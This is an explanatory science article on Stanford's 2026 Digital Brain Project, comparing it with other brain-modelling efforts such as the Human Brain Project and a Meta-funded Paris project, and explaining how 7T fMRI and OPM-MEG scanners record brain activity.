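# Stanford's plan to build a digital twin of the human brain

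## What has Stanford announced?

Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched the Stanford Digital Brain Project on 2 November 2026. The project aims to build a computer model that predicts how the human brain responds to what a person sees, hears and does. Over five years, the researchers intend to record the brain activity of roughly 100 people and train an artificial neural network on the recordings. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units. Training gradually changes the strength of the connections until the program's output comes close to the examples it has to match.

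Neuroscientists can already predict some brain responses, such as how visual areas react to a picture. According to the project's official page, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), nobody can yet predict in detail how a brain will respond to any given sight, task, disease or treatment. The Stanford team wants to build a model that can. Researchers could then try an experiment on a computer before scanning a person, or instead of scanning one. The institute hopes the model will later help doctors treat brain disorders.

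### People, money and schedule

Dan Yamins and Russell Poldrack are two of the project's leaders, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Neuroscience News*. Yamins works in computer science and psychology, and has spent his career simulating parts of the brain with neural networks. Poldrack is a professor of psychology, psychiatry and behavioural sciences. The psychologist Kalanit Grill-Spector helps lead the data collection, according to *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) in the student newspaper, The Stanford Daily. The consortium also includes the psychologist Justin Gardner; Laura Gwilliams, who holds posts in psychology and linguistics; and Ehsan Adeli, who works in psychiatry and computer science.

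Private donors are funding the project. Mark Stevens, a billionaire venture capitalist, and his wife, Mary Stevens, gave what the institute calls "foundational support", and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai, whose name the institute bears, made an additional gift. Stanford would not disclose the sum, according to *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), an article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Without that figure, outsiders cannot check whether the money matches the amount of scanning.

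The team hopes to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging data, an average of 140 hours for each of the roughly 100 participants. Over five years, that is some 54 hours of recording a week across two kinds of scanner. 7T fMRI tracks blood oxygen in the brain at a scale of about a millimetre, and OPM-MEG, a wearable helmet, measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond.

None of this recording could start at the launch. In the United States, an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people for ethical problems, has to approve such a study before the researchers recruit anyone. On 11 November Chan reported that the team was still waiting for approval, and the institute's news items up to 26 November don't mention it. The plan Stanford announced in November has donors, scanners and a team in place, but no participants or model yet.

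### What kind of model it would be

The project page describes the planned product as a foundation model, a large neural network that learns from a broad body of data and that people then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots, for example, learn from a huge quantity of text and can then translate, summarise or answer questions. Yamins compared the planned model to these language models in 2025 in *Building AI simulations of the human brain*, a conversation with Nicholas Weiler, the host of the institute's podcast. The brain model would learn from recordings of brain activity instead of text. Weiler asked whether such a model could predict what the brain would do in any given situation. Yamins called that the ideal but said it "remains to be seen" whether the model could do this.

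The planned network would also be an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from what a person sees, hears or does. Suppose a short film clip shows a dog running along a beach and barking. The computer converts the pictures and sound into long lists of numbers and feeds them to the network. The network then predicts the signal a scanner would pick up from each small cube of brain tissue at each moment of the clip. These predictions can be laid over an image of the brain to form a map that changes as the clip runs. Activity might rise in areas that respond to movement while the dog runs, and in the hearing areas when it barks.

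During training, the researchers compare the predicted map with recordings from people who watched the clip, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The proper test uses clips the network has never processed. If the predictions still resemble the recordings, the network has learned something that applies beyond the clips it trained on.

Models of this sort already exist. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes one that the company says predicts the brain's response to "almost any sight or sound". Stanford wants its model to cover more of what the brain does. Yamins told Weiler that users could give a digital brain images and sounds, have it issue the equivalent of a command to move an arm, and examine what it would remember or pay attention to. The team also plans to train the model to match participants' behaviour as well as their scanner recordings.

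The researchers also hope to use the model for a harder task, predicting the effects of perturbations, which are deliberate changes to brain activity. Yamins gave Chan the example of moving a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one: "Where do you perturb so that will happen?" A model can predict responses to films very well and still get this wrong, because recordings of people simply watching films don't show how the brain responds to such changes.

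### Ten campaigns

The team has divided the work into ten research campaigns, each meant to add a new domain of mental function to a single model. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute describes only Campaign 01, "Audio-Visual Scene Descriptions", on the project page. Participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make judgements from memory and describe what they experienced. Each person does the tasks with one scanner and then again with the other.

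The scenes are what neuroscientists call naturalistic stimuli, which are films, stories or games that resemble everyday experience. A more traditional experiment might show a striped pattern or a single word repeatedly and change one feature at a time. This makes it easier to tell which feature caused a response, but such isolated stimuli are rare in daily life. A film engages sight, hearing, language and memory together. However, many things in a film change at once, so it is harder to tell which of them the brain was responding to.

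Campaign 01 is a compromise between the two approaches because it adds tasks to the films. If two people watch the same clip, one listening for a voice and the other looking for a face, their brains will respond differently. A model that receives only the clip has to predict the same response for both. To predict the difference, it needs information about the task and training examples in which the task varies.

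The page has no titles, tasks or dates for the other nine campaigns. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), a Slovenian report on the launch, lists perception, memory, language, movement and decision-making among the processes that the researchers will record. Campaign 01 already covers perception, memory and language, so movement and decision-making are likely candidates for later campaigns. In 2025 Yamins also mentioned motor tasks and said he wanted the model to cover abilities such as reaching for objects and opening bottles. It is still unclear what each campaign would cover and how many of the 14,000 hours it would get. If every participant took part in all ten campaigns and the hours were split evenly, each campaign would have about 14 hours per person.

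### The work cycle

The project page sets out the work in five steps:

1. Design. The researchers build tasks that call on several mental abilities at once.
2. Measure. They record where brain activity occurs, how it unfolds in time and what the participant does.
3. Model. They train the network in stages, on data from many people, both scanners and several tasks. Along the way they work out scaling curves, which plot how the model's predictions improve as the data or the network grows.
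4. Validate. They test the model on conditions that they kept out of the training, on recordings from other research groups and against simpler models.
5. Refine. They use the results to improve the model and to choose the next experiments.

On its page, the team commits to testing the model on recordings from other groups and comparing it with simpler models, but it gives no score that would count as success or failure. Recordings from other groups are a hard test because a network can learn the quirks of one laboratory's scanners and volunteers, and then fail elsewhere. The comparison with simpler models would show whether the large model's size improves its predictions.

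The order of the steps also lets the team change its plan. If the scaling curves flatten early, for example, the team could collect a different kind of data in the next campaign instead of more of the same. It could not do this if it recorded for five years in a single session and built a model only at the end.

Stanford has tried out some of the computing. The project page says the training technique is Counterfactual World Modeling, in which a network learns to predict how a scene will continue and how it would have continued if something in it had been different. According to Stanford's *Milestone*, an undated notice about the university's computing cluster Marlowe, Yamins's team trained a network of this type for 24 hours on 192 H100 chips. The network had 80 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The run used 45% of the chips' theoretical computing capacity, and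 a full training run of 30 days is to follow. The trial confirmed that Stanford's machines can train a network of that size, but not how well such a network predicts brain activity, although the notice's headline calls the brain model "validated". The project's own brain recordings do not exist yet.

### Is it a digital twin, and of whom?

The institute titled its launch notice "Stanford Digital Brain Project to measure and model the human brain". The terms on the project page are "predictive model" and "digital observatory". The headline "Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human" is wrong, since nobody at Stanford has announced a copy of a human being. It is a shortened version of the headline in The Transmitter, which ends with the word "brain".

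Whether "digital twin of the human brain" is the right term depends on the definition. The term came out of planning work at NASA around 2010, and an early definition described a simulation that would "mirror the life of its flying twin", meaning one particular spacecraft or aircraft. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives a strict modern definition. A digital twin must imitate the structure, context and behaviour of a real system, be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", make predictions and inform decisions. Information therefore has to flow both ways between the model and the original. For instance, engineers might update the twin of an aircraft engine after each flight and use it to decide when that engine needs maintenance.

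The Stanford plan meets part of this definition. Its whole purpose is prediction, and its refining step resembles a two-way flow, since new recordings would improve the model and the model's results would shape the next recordings. But the National Academies say that the two-way flow allows a twin to be "tailored to a particular physical counterpart" and to change as the counterpart changes. Stanford would pool recordings from about 100 people, so its model would not correspond to any single brain. The human brain in general does not fit the description either, because it is an abstraction from many brains, each of which ages and learns in its own way. The committee does accept very large and diffuse counterparts, including forests and the global atmosphere, but the atmosphere is a single thing that instruments can keep measuring.

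The definition is even stricter for brains. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, which presents a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang, defines a digital twin brain as a model that researchers build from one specific person's brain and keep updating with new measurements. Zhang treats the link to an individual as the key distinction between a twin and a large simulation. By this definition, the Stanford model would clearly be a simulation.

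Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any model that predicts a real system's behaviour well enough to stand in for it in experiments. Meta says that TRIBE v2 "acts as a digital twin of human neural activity". At Stanford, Andreas Tolias and colleagues gave the name to a model of the mouse visual cortex, which they trained on recordings from mice watching action films. Several experts told the National Academies committee that there is no agreed definition, and the committee accepted that other definitions have value in other settings. The looser use isn't wrong, but it can mislead readers who know the term from engineering, who will expect a model of one particular system. In *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), the committee also reported a feeling across its hearings that publicity about digital twins "currently outweighs the evidence base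 of success".

Yamins told Weiler in 2025, more than a year before the launch, that the idea is to capture the processes by which brains handle information and make decisions, and to leave out "the memories of any one individual or anything like that". He said a model of an individual person would be "quite beyond our capacities at this point". The project page is consistent with this, since it describes one model that learns from multiple subjects. In the loose sense, then, the Stanford model would be a digital twin of processes that human brains have in common, rather than of any one person's brain.

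In the long term, however, the institute hopes that the model will help to identify differences between patients and guide "personalized interventions". Researchers can compare a patient with a model of what brains share, or adjust the model to fit that patient's own recordings. An adjusted model would be closer to a twin in the strict sense, especially if doctors kept updating it. The project page does not explain how the team would apply the shared model to a single patient.

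### What Yamins expects it not to do

In the same interview, Yamins said the digital brain "won't have a personality" and would not work as a therapist. He also did not think it would rival people in making complex decisions about major life events. It is meant to capture what he called the things that "seem easy about being human", such as understanding a scene or a spoken word, grasping an object or remembering something one has just heard. When Weiler suggested that the model might still show something of how a sad film makes people sad, Yamins agreed and counted this among the more automatic responses.

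Yamins said the brain model would probably make imperfect predictions, as language models do. It also has much less data to learn from. He estimated that a large language model trains on about 10,000 times more text than one person encounters in a lifetime. He hoped to collect enough brain data to capture the features that people have in common, but did not propose to collect it on the scale of the internet.

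The Transmitter reported at the launch that questions remained about the project's scientific usefulness and feasibility. Nine days later, its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) described neuroscientists as divided over whether foundation models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work. Yamins describes the goal as a runnable but imperfect copy of the algorithms that the brain carries out. But when Weiler suggested that existing AI networks and the brain might perform similar computations, Yamins replied that researchers disagree about what it would mean for two computations to be similar. He would claim only that the networks predict the measured responses well.

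## How does the project compare with other attempts to model a brain?

Researchers have tried to model brains in two ways. Some measure cells and connections, write equations for how each cell behaves, and run the equations together on a supercomputer. Others record a working brain and train a neural network until its output resembles the recordings, as Stanford plans to do. The European Union's Human Brain Project took the first approach and ended in 2023 without the simulated brain its founder had promised. Because the Stanford project uses the second, that history is only a partial guide to Stanford's chances. A closer comparison is a project coordinated by a Paris hospital and funded by Meta.

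### Parts or recordings

A model built from parts needs a huge number of measurements, because every simulated neuron needs a shape, electrical properties and a list of the neurons it connects to. Equations then give the voltage across the cell's membrane from one instant to the next. When the voltage climbs high enough, the cell fires and passes a signal on. The equations don't specify what the brain as a whole should do, so any large pattern of activity has to emerge from the cells.

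Each component of such a simulation represents something in the tissue. A researcher can weaken one type of connection, or block the channels that let sodium into a cell, and watch the effect spread through the circuit. This makes the simulation useful for studying how a drug or a mutation works. The results depend on accurate measurements, though, and a simulation with many guessed values can run without errors and still behave nothing like a real brain.

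A fitted network needs many hours of recordings, with an exact log of what the person was seeing, hearing and doing, but no measurements of single cells. It can then predict the person's scans during a new film. However, its artificial units don't correspond to particular cells, so nobody can use it directly to find out what happens when one type of cell dies. Its predictions also become less reliable the more a situation differs from its training data. For example, recordings of people watching films offer little basis for predicting the effect of a sedative. A good enough cell-level simulation could, in principle, predict that effect from what the drug does to the cells.

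### The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to reconstruct a rodent brain in a computer. According to the project's *FAQ*, experiments alone could never measure all the parts. The human brain has nearly 100 billion neurons and up to 1,000 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, and a single cell contains more than a trillion organic molecules. Markram's team wanted to find the biological rules for how the parts fit together, so that software could fill in what nobody had measured.

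In July 2009 Markram told a conference audience in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *10 years ago, the Human Brain Project promised to simulate a human* (2019), an excerpt from an article in The Atlantic. Six years later, the simulation effort had produced a model of about 30,000 rodent neurons. The human brain has roughly three million times as many. Some researchers called the model a waste of resources, as Futurism's *Oversold Science* recounts. For the neuroscientist Anne Churchland, models of hundreds of thousands of neurons were enough for her work, and she could not see what 70 billion would add, even if computers could simulate them.

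By then Markram also had European money through the Human Brain Project, which began in October 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes that the EU hoped would boost European industry. Its organisers expected €1 billion. They received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a reprint of a 2023 Nature feature. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's review for the European Commission, attributes the whole €607 million to the EU. That appears to be a mistake, since the Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* gives the same total "including partner contributions".

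In 2014, within a year of the project's launch, Markram and the two other members of its executive committee cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains produce abilities such as memory and language. A network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists then signed a letter to the European Commission, complaining that the project was poorly managed and had partly strayed from its scientific goals. Markram later described the split as a dispute over how to divide the money. The EU appointed independent specialists, who recommended setting clearer goals and returning cognitive neuroscience to the core programme. In February 2015 the board of directors voted to replace the three-person committee with a larger one.

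After that the project concentrated on data and software. A 2019 article in The Atlantic, partly preserved in downes.ca's *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise*, described this as a rebranding. Katrin Amunts, the project's scientific director, replied that the proposal had included a shared research infrastructure from the start. Both accounts are fair, since the infrastructure was in the plan but most people had heard only about the simulated brain. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubted that the project would have won its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

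The Human Brain Project had not simulated a whole human brain when its funding ended in September 2023. It had produced a detailed atlas that combines maps of around 200 brain regions, which researchers used to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They had also mapped part of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. Other members had built personalised brain models for people with epilepsy, which a clinical trial was testing. Most of the project's data and tools went into EBRAINS, an online platform where outside scientists can run their own simulations.

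Pipa and colleagues count more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies. They judge that the project met its objective, which they take to have been building a computing infrastructure for neuroscience. But it missed the objective Markram announced in Oxford. Publication counts are also a poor measure of what anyone learned. Yves Frégnac, a cognitive scientist who belonged to the project, told Nature, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

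### Which of these lessons apply to Stanford

Stanford's plan does not face the obstacle that defeated Markram's. Poldrack told Chan that the aim is "a large artificial neural network model", and a network of that kind can make useful predictions before anyone knows how the cells are wired. It is also easier to check than a half-finished simulation of a whole brain, because the team can score its predictions against held-back recordings throughout the project, starting in the first year.

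Stanford is more open to another criticism of the Human Brain Project, that it had no list of questions to answer. David Hansel, a neuroscientist in Paris, said that project's goal was basically "to understand the brain". Stanford's goal of predicting the brain's response to any sight, task, disease or treatment is nearly as broad, and the institute has described only one of its ten campaigns. Validation tests will show how well the model predicts, but someone will still have to decide which predictions are useful.

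Fragmentation is a smaller danger. In 2016 the Human Brain Project launched six computing platforms, which Amunts said were at first "rather independent", and it spent its last three years trying to connect them. Even in 2023 the robotics group had no link to the clinical one. Stanford intends to train a single network on everything, so the parts have to fit together from the start. But a network that learns a new kind of task can get worse at the old ones, so the team would have to check its earlier results after each campaign.

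The two projects also differ in who can intervene. The 2014 letter had an effect because its signatories could appeal to a public funder, which could send in reviewers. Stanford's money comes from private donors. A single university is less likely to split in public than a network of 155 institutions, but outside scientists who think the work has gone wrong will have fewer ways to change it.

The atlas and EBRAINS have outlived the project that produced them. This is encouraging for Stanford, since the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises to make its datasets and models freely available to researchers worldwide. But shared data need upkeep, and in March 2023 the European Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep EBRAINS running. The platform later secured EU money for a second version, according to its slides for applicants (EBRAINS, 2025). Stanford will need someone to pay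 for storage and support after its own five years are over.

### The Paris-led project

The Stanford project's nearest counterpart is the similarly named Digital Brain Project. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation, a private non-profit hospital in Paris, coordinates it in partnership with the Université de Montréal, and Meta funds it. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the hospital and Meta's AI laboratory had already announced a $2.2 million research partnership, which the hospital described a month later in *Un nouvel espoir pour les patients souffrant d’épilepsie pharmaco-résistante* (2025).

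The Paris-led project opened in April 2026 with $5 million and a call for applications. Fifty-eight teams applied by the May deadline, and an independent scientific committee chose nine. On 30 July the Rothschild Hospital Foundation announced their names and a further $10 million (*The Digital Brain Project*, 2026). Five of the teams work in the United States, two in Geneva, one in Canada and one in France. A tenth laboratory, run by the Paris neurosurgeon Pierre Bourdillon, also takes part. Each chosen team receives up to $500,000, for a total of at most $4.5 million. The foundation said in July that details of the extra $10 million would follow.

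Participants will play interactive games, solve problems and make decisions inside brain scanners. The organisers chose games because a player has to see, understand language, plan and move more or less at once. Games also make the modelling harder, because what appears on the screen depends on what the player has just done. Everyone who watches a film receives the same pictures and sound, so researchers can compare many brains at the same moment. No two game sessions are alike, so the network has to process the player's actions as well as the pictures. The teams will pair these sessions with controlled tests of thinking and reasoning, which should make the results easier to interpret.

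Other groups are also moving from passive viewing to video games. The Algonauts Project, which runs public contests in predicting brain activity, has chosen video games for its next challenge, due to start at the end of 2026. Some of the Paris-led work will stay closer to traditional vision research. A team from Columbia, Western University in Canada and the University of Glasgow will use 7T fMRI to improve models of how the brain processes what people see, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Grant from Meta for the Digital Brain Project* (2026).

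The table sets the two projects side by side.

| | Stanford project | Paris-led project |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One university | Nine funded teams in four countries, plus a tenth laboratory in Paris |
| Scale | About 100 people and 14,000 hours | Number of people and hours not announced |
| Tasks | Films with attention, memory and language tasks in the first campaign | Games, problem-solving and decisions, plus controlled tests |
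| Instruments | 7T fMRI and OPM-MEG, both for each participant | Scanners such as magnetoencephalography or high-field MRI |
| Money | Private donors, sum undisclosed | Meta, $15 million |
| Governance | A Stanford consortium | An executive committee from the hospital, the Université de Montréal and Meta; an independent scientific committee |
| Access | Free to researchers, with controlled access where appropriate | All anonymised data public, and the models too |

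Stanford is working at one site, so it can use the same machines and procedure throughout and record each person with both kinds of scanner. The Paris-led teams will have to make recordings from different laboratories comparable, which the foundation plans to do with strict common protocols. But their network is less likely to learn the quirks of a single laboratory.

The Paris-led organisers aim to build the largest collection of human brain activity ever recorded with naturalistic stimuli. Stanford's target is 14,000 hours, but the Paris-led organisers have no target of their own, so it is not yet clear which collection will be larger.

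Stanford has committed to testing its model on other groups' recordings, and could use the Paris-led collection for this. The test would be demanding, because a model that has learned mainly from films would have to predict brain activity in people playing games. IVADO, a Montreal AI research consortium that also plans an open foundation model of brain activity and behaviour, may produce a third collection.

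Poldrack helps lead the work at Stanford and is one of six members of the scientific committee that selects the Paris-led project's teams and checks the quality of the evaluation. This could help the two projects adopt compatible formats and tests, but it also means that a leader of one helps decide who gets money from the other. No Stanford laboratory is among the nine teams, so none of Meta's first-round grants went to his university.

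### The Enigma Project

Stanford's Enigma Project also models brains, but it works with animals. Andreas Tolias, whose group built the model of the mouse visual cortex, leads the project. His team records an animal's behaviour and the activity of its individual neurons while it looks at pictures or films. It then trains transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to learn how the images, neural activity and behaviour are related. The networks have about a billion parameters, and the team has scaled up its training from 8 to 64 chips, according to Stanford's *The Enigma Project*. The 80-billion-parameter network that Yamins's group has tried is about 80 times larger.

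Like the Stanford Digital Brain Project, Enigma fits networks to recordings, but its recordings are much more detailed. A human fMRI scan blends the signals from a great many neurons into one reading for each small cube of the brain. Tolias's team can compare its predictions with single cells, which researchers cannot normally do in healthy people because it means opening the skull. Enigma can therefore show how well the method works under far better conditions than Stanford will have with human volunteers, though success with an animal's visual system does not guarantee success with human language or memory. Tolias told Stanford Medicine (2025) that it should eventually be possible to build digital twins "of at least parts of the human brain".

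### What the models are for

Yamins told Weiler that the project's core purpose is biomedical, to understand brains well enough to keep them healthy and treat them when something goes wrong, which he distinguished from "a kind of direct AI goal." The Paris-led project has both medical and AI aims. The Rothschild hospital's call for applications includes support for "next-generation artificial intelligence systems" among its aims, although the July announcement gave more space to neuroscience and patients. Meta, which funds the Paris-led project, released its own brain-prediction model, TRIBE v2, in March 2026 and listed better AI systems and the treatment of neurological disorders among its uses.

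These purposes may affect what the teams record. The Paris-led call is for data on reasoning, action and planning, which AI developers also want to improve in their systems. Stanford's first campaign focuses on attention, memory and language, which neurologists routinely test in patients. But the overlap is large, and a good model of either kind would interest both doctors and AI companies.

Some researchers hope that brain models could also make AI safer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a research roadmap that Tolias co-wrote, starts from the observation that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without too much danger, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. These abilities come from the brain's structure and the way it learns, so engineers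 who understood how the brain produces them might build them into machines. The most concrete example is vision, where a photograph of a cat can be altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet an AI system mistakes the cat for something else. Mineault and colleagues propose to build a digital twin of a sensory system that resists such tricks, find out which of its internal computations make it resistant, and copy those into AI systems.

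As Mineault and colleagues acknowledge, an obvious difficulty with the plan is that humans are not especially safe. They wage war, favour their own groups and fall for manipulation, and a faithful copy of a human brain would have the same faults. The roadmap therefore proposes copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. But engineers would need to know which properties of the brain produce the good behaviour, which Mineault and colleagues concede is very hard to forecast. Perception is the most likely place to start, because researchers can test directly whether a copied feature makes an AI system harder to fool. Stanford's model might help with perception, but it would have much less to offer on cooperation or moral judgement, since Yamins does not expect it to have a personality.

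## What can the two scanners record, and what do they miss?

Stanford's 7T fMRI scanner detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind the brain activity that causes them, while its OPM-MEG scanner detects magnetic fields that arise at the same moment as the activity. Neither scanner can single out one neuron. According to the University of Warwick's summary of Zhang's review, how faithful any brain twin can be depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power.

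### How fMRI turns blood flow into a picture

An MRI scanner surrounds the head with a strong magnetic field, which lines up some of the hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water. A radio pulse tips these nuclei, and they give off a faint signal that fades in a fraction of a second. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes slightly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen, which makes the signal nearby fade faster.

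When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen, and the small blood vessels around them widen and bring in more fresh blood than the neurons need. The surplus washes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, so the fMRI signal lasts longer and that spot on the scan looks brighter. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) measured these steps in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. Where the fMRI signal rose, it grew by only 0.37%, while blood flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%.

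The blood also responds slowly, so two bursts of activity half a second apart blur into one. Van Den Brink, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Small Vessel Function Using 7T MRI*, showed healthy older people a visual stimulus lasting half a second. The signal in their visual areas rose by about 0.7% at its peak and stayed above half that level for 4 seconds. In the hearing areas, the signal peaks three to four seconds after a brief sound starts, according to *Characterisation of the BOLD response time course*.

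The signal comes from blood, so it also depends on the health of the blood vessels. In Van Den Brink's study, the response lasted about 3.4 seconds instead of 4 in patients with small vessel disease, a common cause of stroke and dementia. Such a difference could show up in a model as a difference in the neurons, which matters because Stanford hopes to compare patients.

A more basic problem is that the fMRI signal and oxygen use can change in opposite directions. Epp and colleagues found this in about 40% of the voxels (the small cubes of tissue that each give one reading in a scan) whose signal changed significantly. They estimated oxygen use from MRI, and across whole regions a rising signal did usually go with rising oxygen use. Falling signals were much harder to interpret. *Task-evoked deactivations* also reports that use of glucose, the brain's main fuel, rose in some regions where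 the fMRI signal stayed flat or fell. So even when a model correctly predicts a drop in the fMRI signal, a researcher can be wrong to conclude that the neurons there became less active.

### What 7 tesla adds

Many research scanners use a 3-tesla magnet. The signal grows roughly in proportion to the field strength, according to *How to Implement Clinical 7T MRI*, so a 7-tesla magnet more than doubles it. Researchers can use the extra signal to scan faster or to divide the brain into smaller voxels. In the stronger field, a larger share of the signal also comes from the smallest vessels rather than large veins, as Frisby, Correia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimising 7T‐fMRI for Imaging Regions of Magnetic Susceptibility*. This helps researchers locate brain activity more accurately, because a large vein collects blood from a wide area.

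Typical fMRI studies use voxels 3 mm wide, and 1.6 mm is common at 7 tesla, according to Feinberg, Beckett and colleagues (2023) in *Next-generation MRI scanner*. A reconstruction of rat cortex in *Digital Reconstruction of the Neuro-Glia-Vascular Architecture* has about 84,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, a 1.6 mm voxel would hold about 345,000 neurons. Human neurons are less densely packed, but a voxel of this size still combines the activity of around a hundred thousand cells into one reading.

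Stanford's scanner is a Siemens Magnetom Terra.X Impulse Edition, which arrived in May 2025. When the university unveiled it that October, only one other American institution had one, according to Stanford Radiology (2025). Its main advantage over other 7T machines is its gradient coils, which vary the magnetic field across the head so that the computer can work out where each part of the signal came from. The LUCAS Center for Imaging's *Scanners* lists a maximum gradient of 200 millitesla per metre and a switching rate of 900 tesla per metre per second. Typical 7T scanners reach about 50 and 200, respectively. Operators usually run the coils below their maximum because fast switching can stimulate nerves in the body.

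A faster readout captures more of the signal, which fades while the scanner reads it. Feinberg's team built a scanner at Berkeley with gradient coils of the same specification. At a voxel size of 0.5 mm, the slower readout of a standard coil would have lost about 40% of the signal. The Berkeley scanner imaged the whole brain at 0.56 mm and smaller regions at 0.35 mm. Those voxels are small enough to distinguish layers within the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, which is 1.5 to 4.5 mm thick.

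Stanford's project may well use larger voxels, since the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises "millimeter" resolution and the Berkeley team also had specially built receivers. A 0.56 mm voxel contains less than a twentieth of the tissue in a 1.6 mm voxel, so its signal is much weaker and researchers have to repeat the measurement more times to get a clear result.

### The costs of a stronger magnet

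Magnetic fields distort where air meets tissue, and stronger fields distort more. The distortion is worst just above the air-filled sinuses, on the underside of the front of the temporal lobes and in the part of the frontal lobes behind the eyes. Images of these areas are warped and lose some of the signal. Stanford cannot easily ignore these areas, since they contribute to language, the meaning of words and objects, emotion and social understanding.

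Frisby and colleagues compared ways of recovering the lost signal in 20 volunteers. Head coils with several independently controlled radio transmitters, which Stanford's scanner also has, strengthened the signal overall but not near the sinuses. Reading the signal three times after each radio pulse worked there, because the earliest reading catches the signal before it fades. The extra readings take time and usually force researchers to use larger voxels. In the Cambridge study, the voxels were 2.5 mm wide. Faster gradient coils ease this trade-off, and Feinberg's team took several readings per pulse with 1.16 mm voxels.

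Head movement is also a bigger problem at 7 tesla, mainly because a shift of a millimetre matters more when the voxels are small. Campaign 01 asks participants to describe what they have experienced, and talking moves the head. Noise is another problem for a study of films and speech, because participants have to follow the soundtrack over the scanner. The Berkeley coil reached about 121 decibels with everything running at once, which is safe only with good earplugs.

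### How MEG measures magnetic fields

MEG measures the magnetic field produced by electric currents in neurons, so it does not depend on blood. These small currents flow along a neuron when it receives messages from other neurons. In the cortex, many large neurons lie side by side and point the same way, so their currents add up when thousands of them receive input together. The combined field passes through the skull with little distortion and reaches sensors outside the head with no noticeable delay.

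These fields range from about 10 to 1,000 femtotesla, according to *Single-trial classification of evoked responses to auditory tones using OPM- and SQUID-MEG*. A femtotesla is a millionth of a billionth of a tesla. Milena Kaestner, who directs the Stanford laboratory that houses the system, says in *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’* that a 10-femtotesla signal is around 6 billion times weaker than the Earth's magnetic field. The sensors could pick up a bus driving past the building.

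Stanford therefore built a 13,000-pound room with metal shielding 25 cm thick. Optical fibres bring in light, air-filled tubes carry sound to the participant's ears, and a projector outside shines the pictures through a small hole in the wall. The laboratory also actively cancels some of the remaining magnetic field and has equipment for tracking eye movements, according to the Koret Human Neurosciences Lab's *OPM-MEG Facility*.

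Nobody could wear this helmet inside the 7T scanner, whose magnet is about 700 trillion times stronger than a 10-femtotesla signal. Participants therefore have to do each task twice. The second time, they already know the film, which can change how their brains respond.

### What the wearable sensors change

Older MEG machines use superconducting sensors cooled with liquid helium. The insulation keeps the sensors about 18 mm from the scalp, according to McPherson's abstract *Recording brain activity with OPM-MEG*. The sensors sit in a rigid helmet that comes in one size, so the gap is even larger for a child.

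An optically pumped magnetometer does not need this cooling. *An integrated full-head OPM-MEG system based on 128 zero-field sensors* (Alem, Hughes and colleagues, 2023) describes the FieldLine sensors, in which a laser shines through a tiny cell of rubidium vapour. A magnetic field changes how much light the atoms let through, and a detector on the other side measures the change. The centre of the cell is 5 mm from the outside of the casing, which can rest on the scalp. Magnetic fields weaken rapidly with distance, so placing the sensor closer to the brain can increase its sensitivity. McPherson, a physicist who works with Stanford's FieldLine system, estimates the potential gain at three to five times.

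The sensors also fit different heads and move with the wearer, so Stanford researchers can study children more easily or record two people interacting. Participants can move their arms without keeping their heads perfectly still, which could help if later campaigns include movement. But the wearer has to stay inside the shielded room, and moving the head carries the sensors through any remaining background field. That can produce a false signal much larger than the brain's.

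Stanford has published the number of sensors but no noise or bandwidth figures for its own system. The tests by Alem and colleagues, most of whom worked for FieldLine, give an idea of what to expect:

- **Noise.** The average noise was about 20 femtotesla per root hertz, the usual unit for such sensors, even after the team had cleaned up the data. Cooled sensors manage about 2. The brain signals were stronger than on an older cooled machine, but so was the background noise. Part of that noise came from the cooled machine itself, which stood in the same room.
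- **Background field.** The sensors worked accurately up to 15 nanotesla in either direction, a tiny fraction of the Earth's field. An uncorrected field of just 1 nanotesla could make a sensor pick up about 5% of a field pointing in the wrong direction.
- **Bandwidth.** The response stayed even up to about 150 cycles a second and weakened noticeably by 350. This covers most of the brain rhythms that researchers study with MEG, but not the very fast ripples that interest epilepsy specialists. Newer helium sensors reach 2,000 cycles a second, according to *A fully integrated whole-head helium OPM MEG*.

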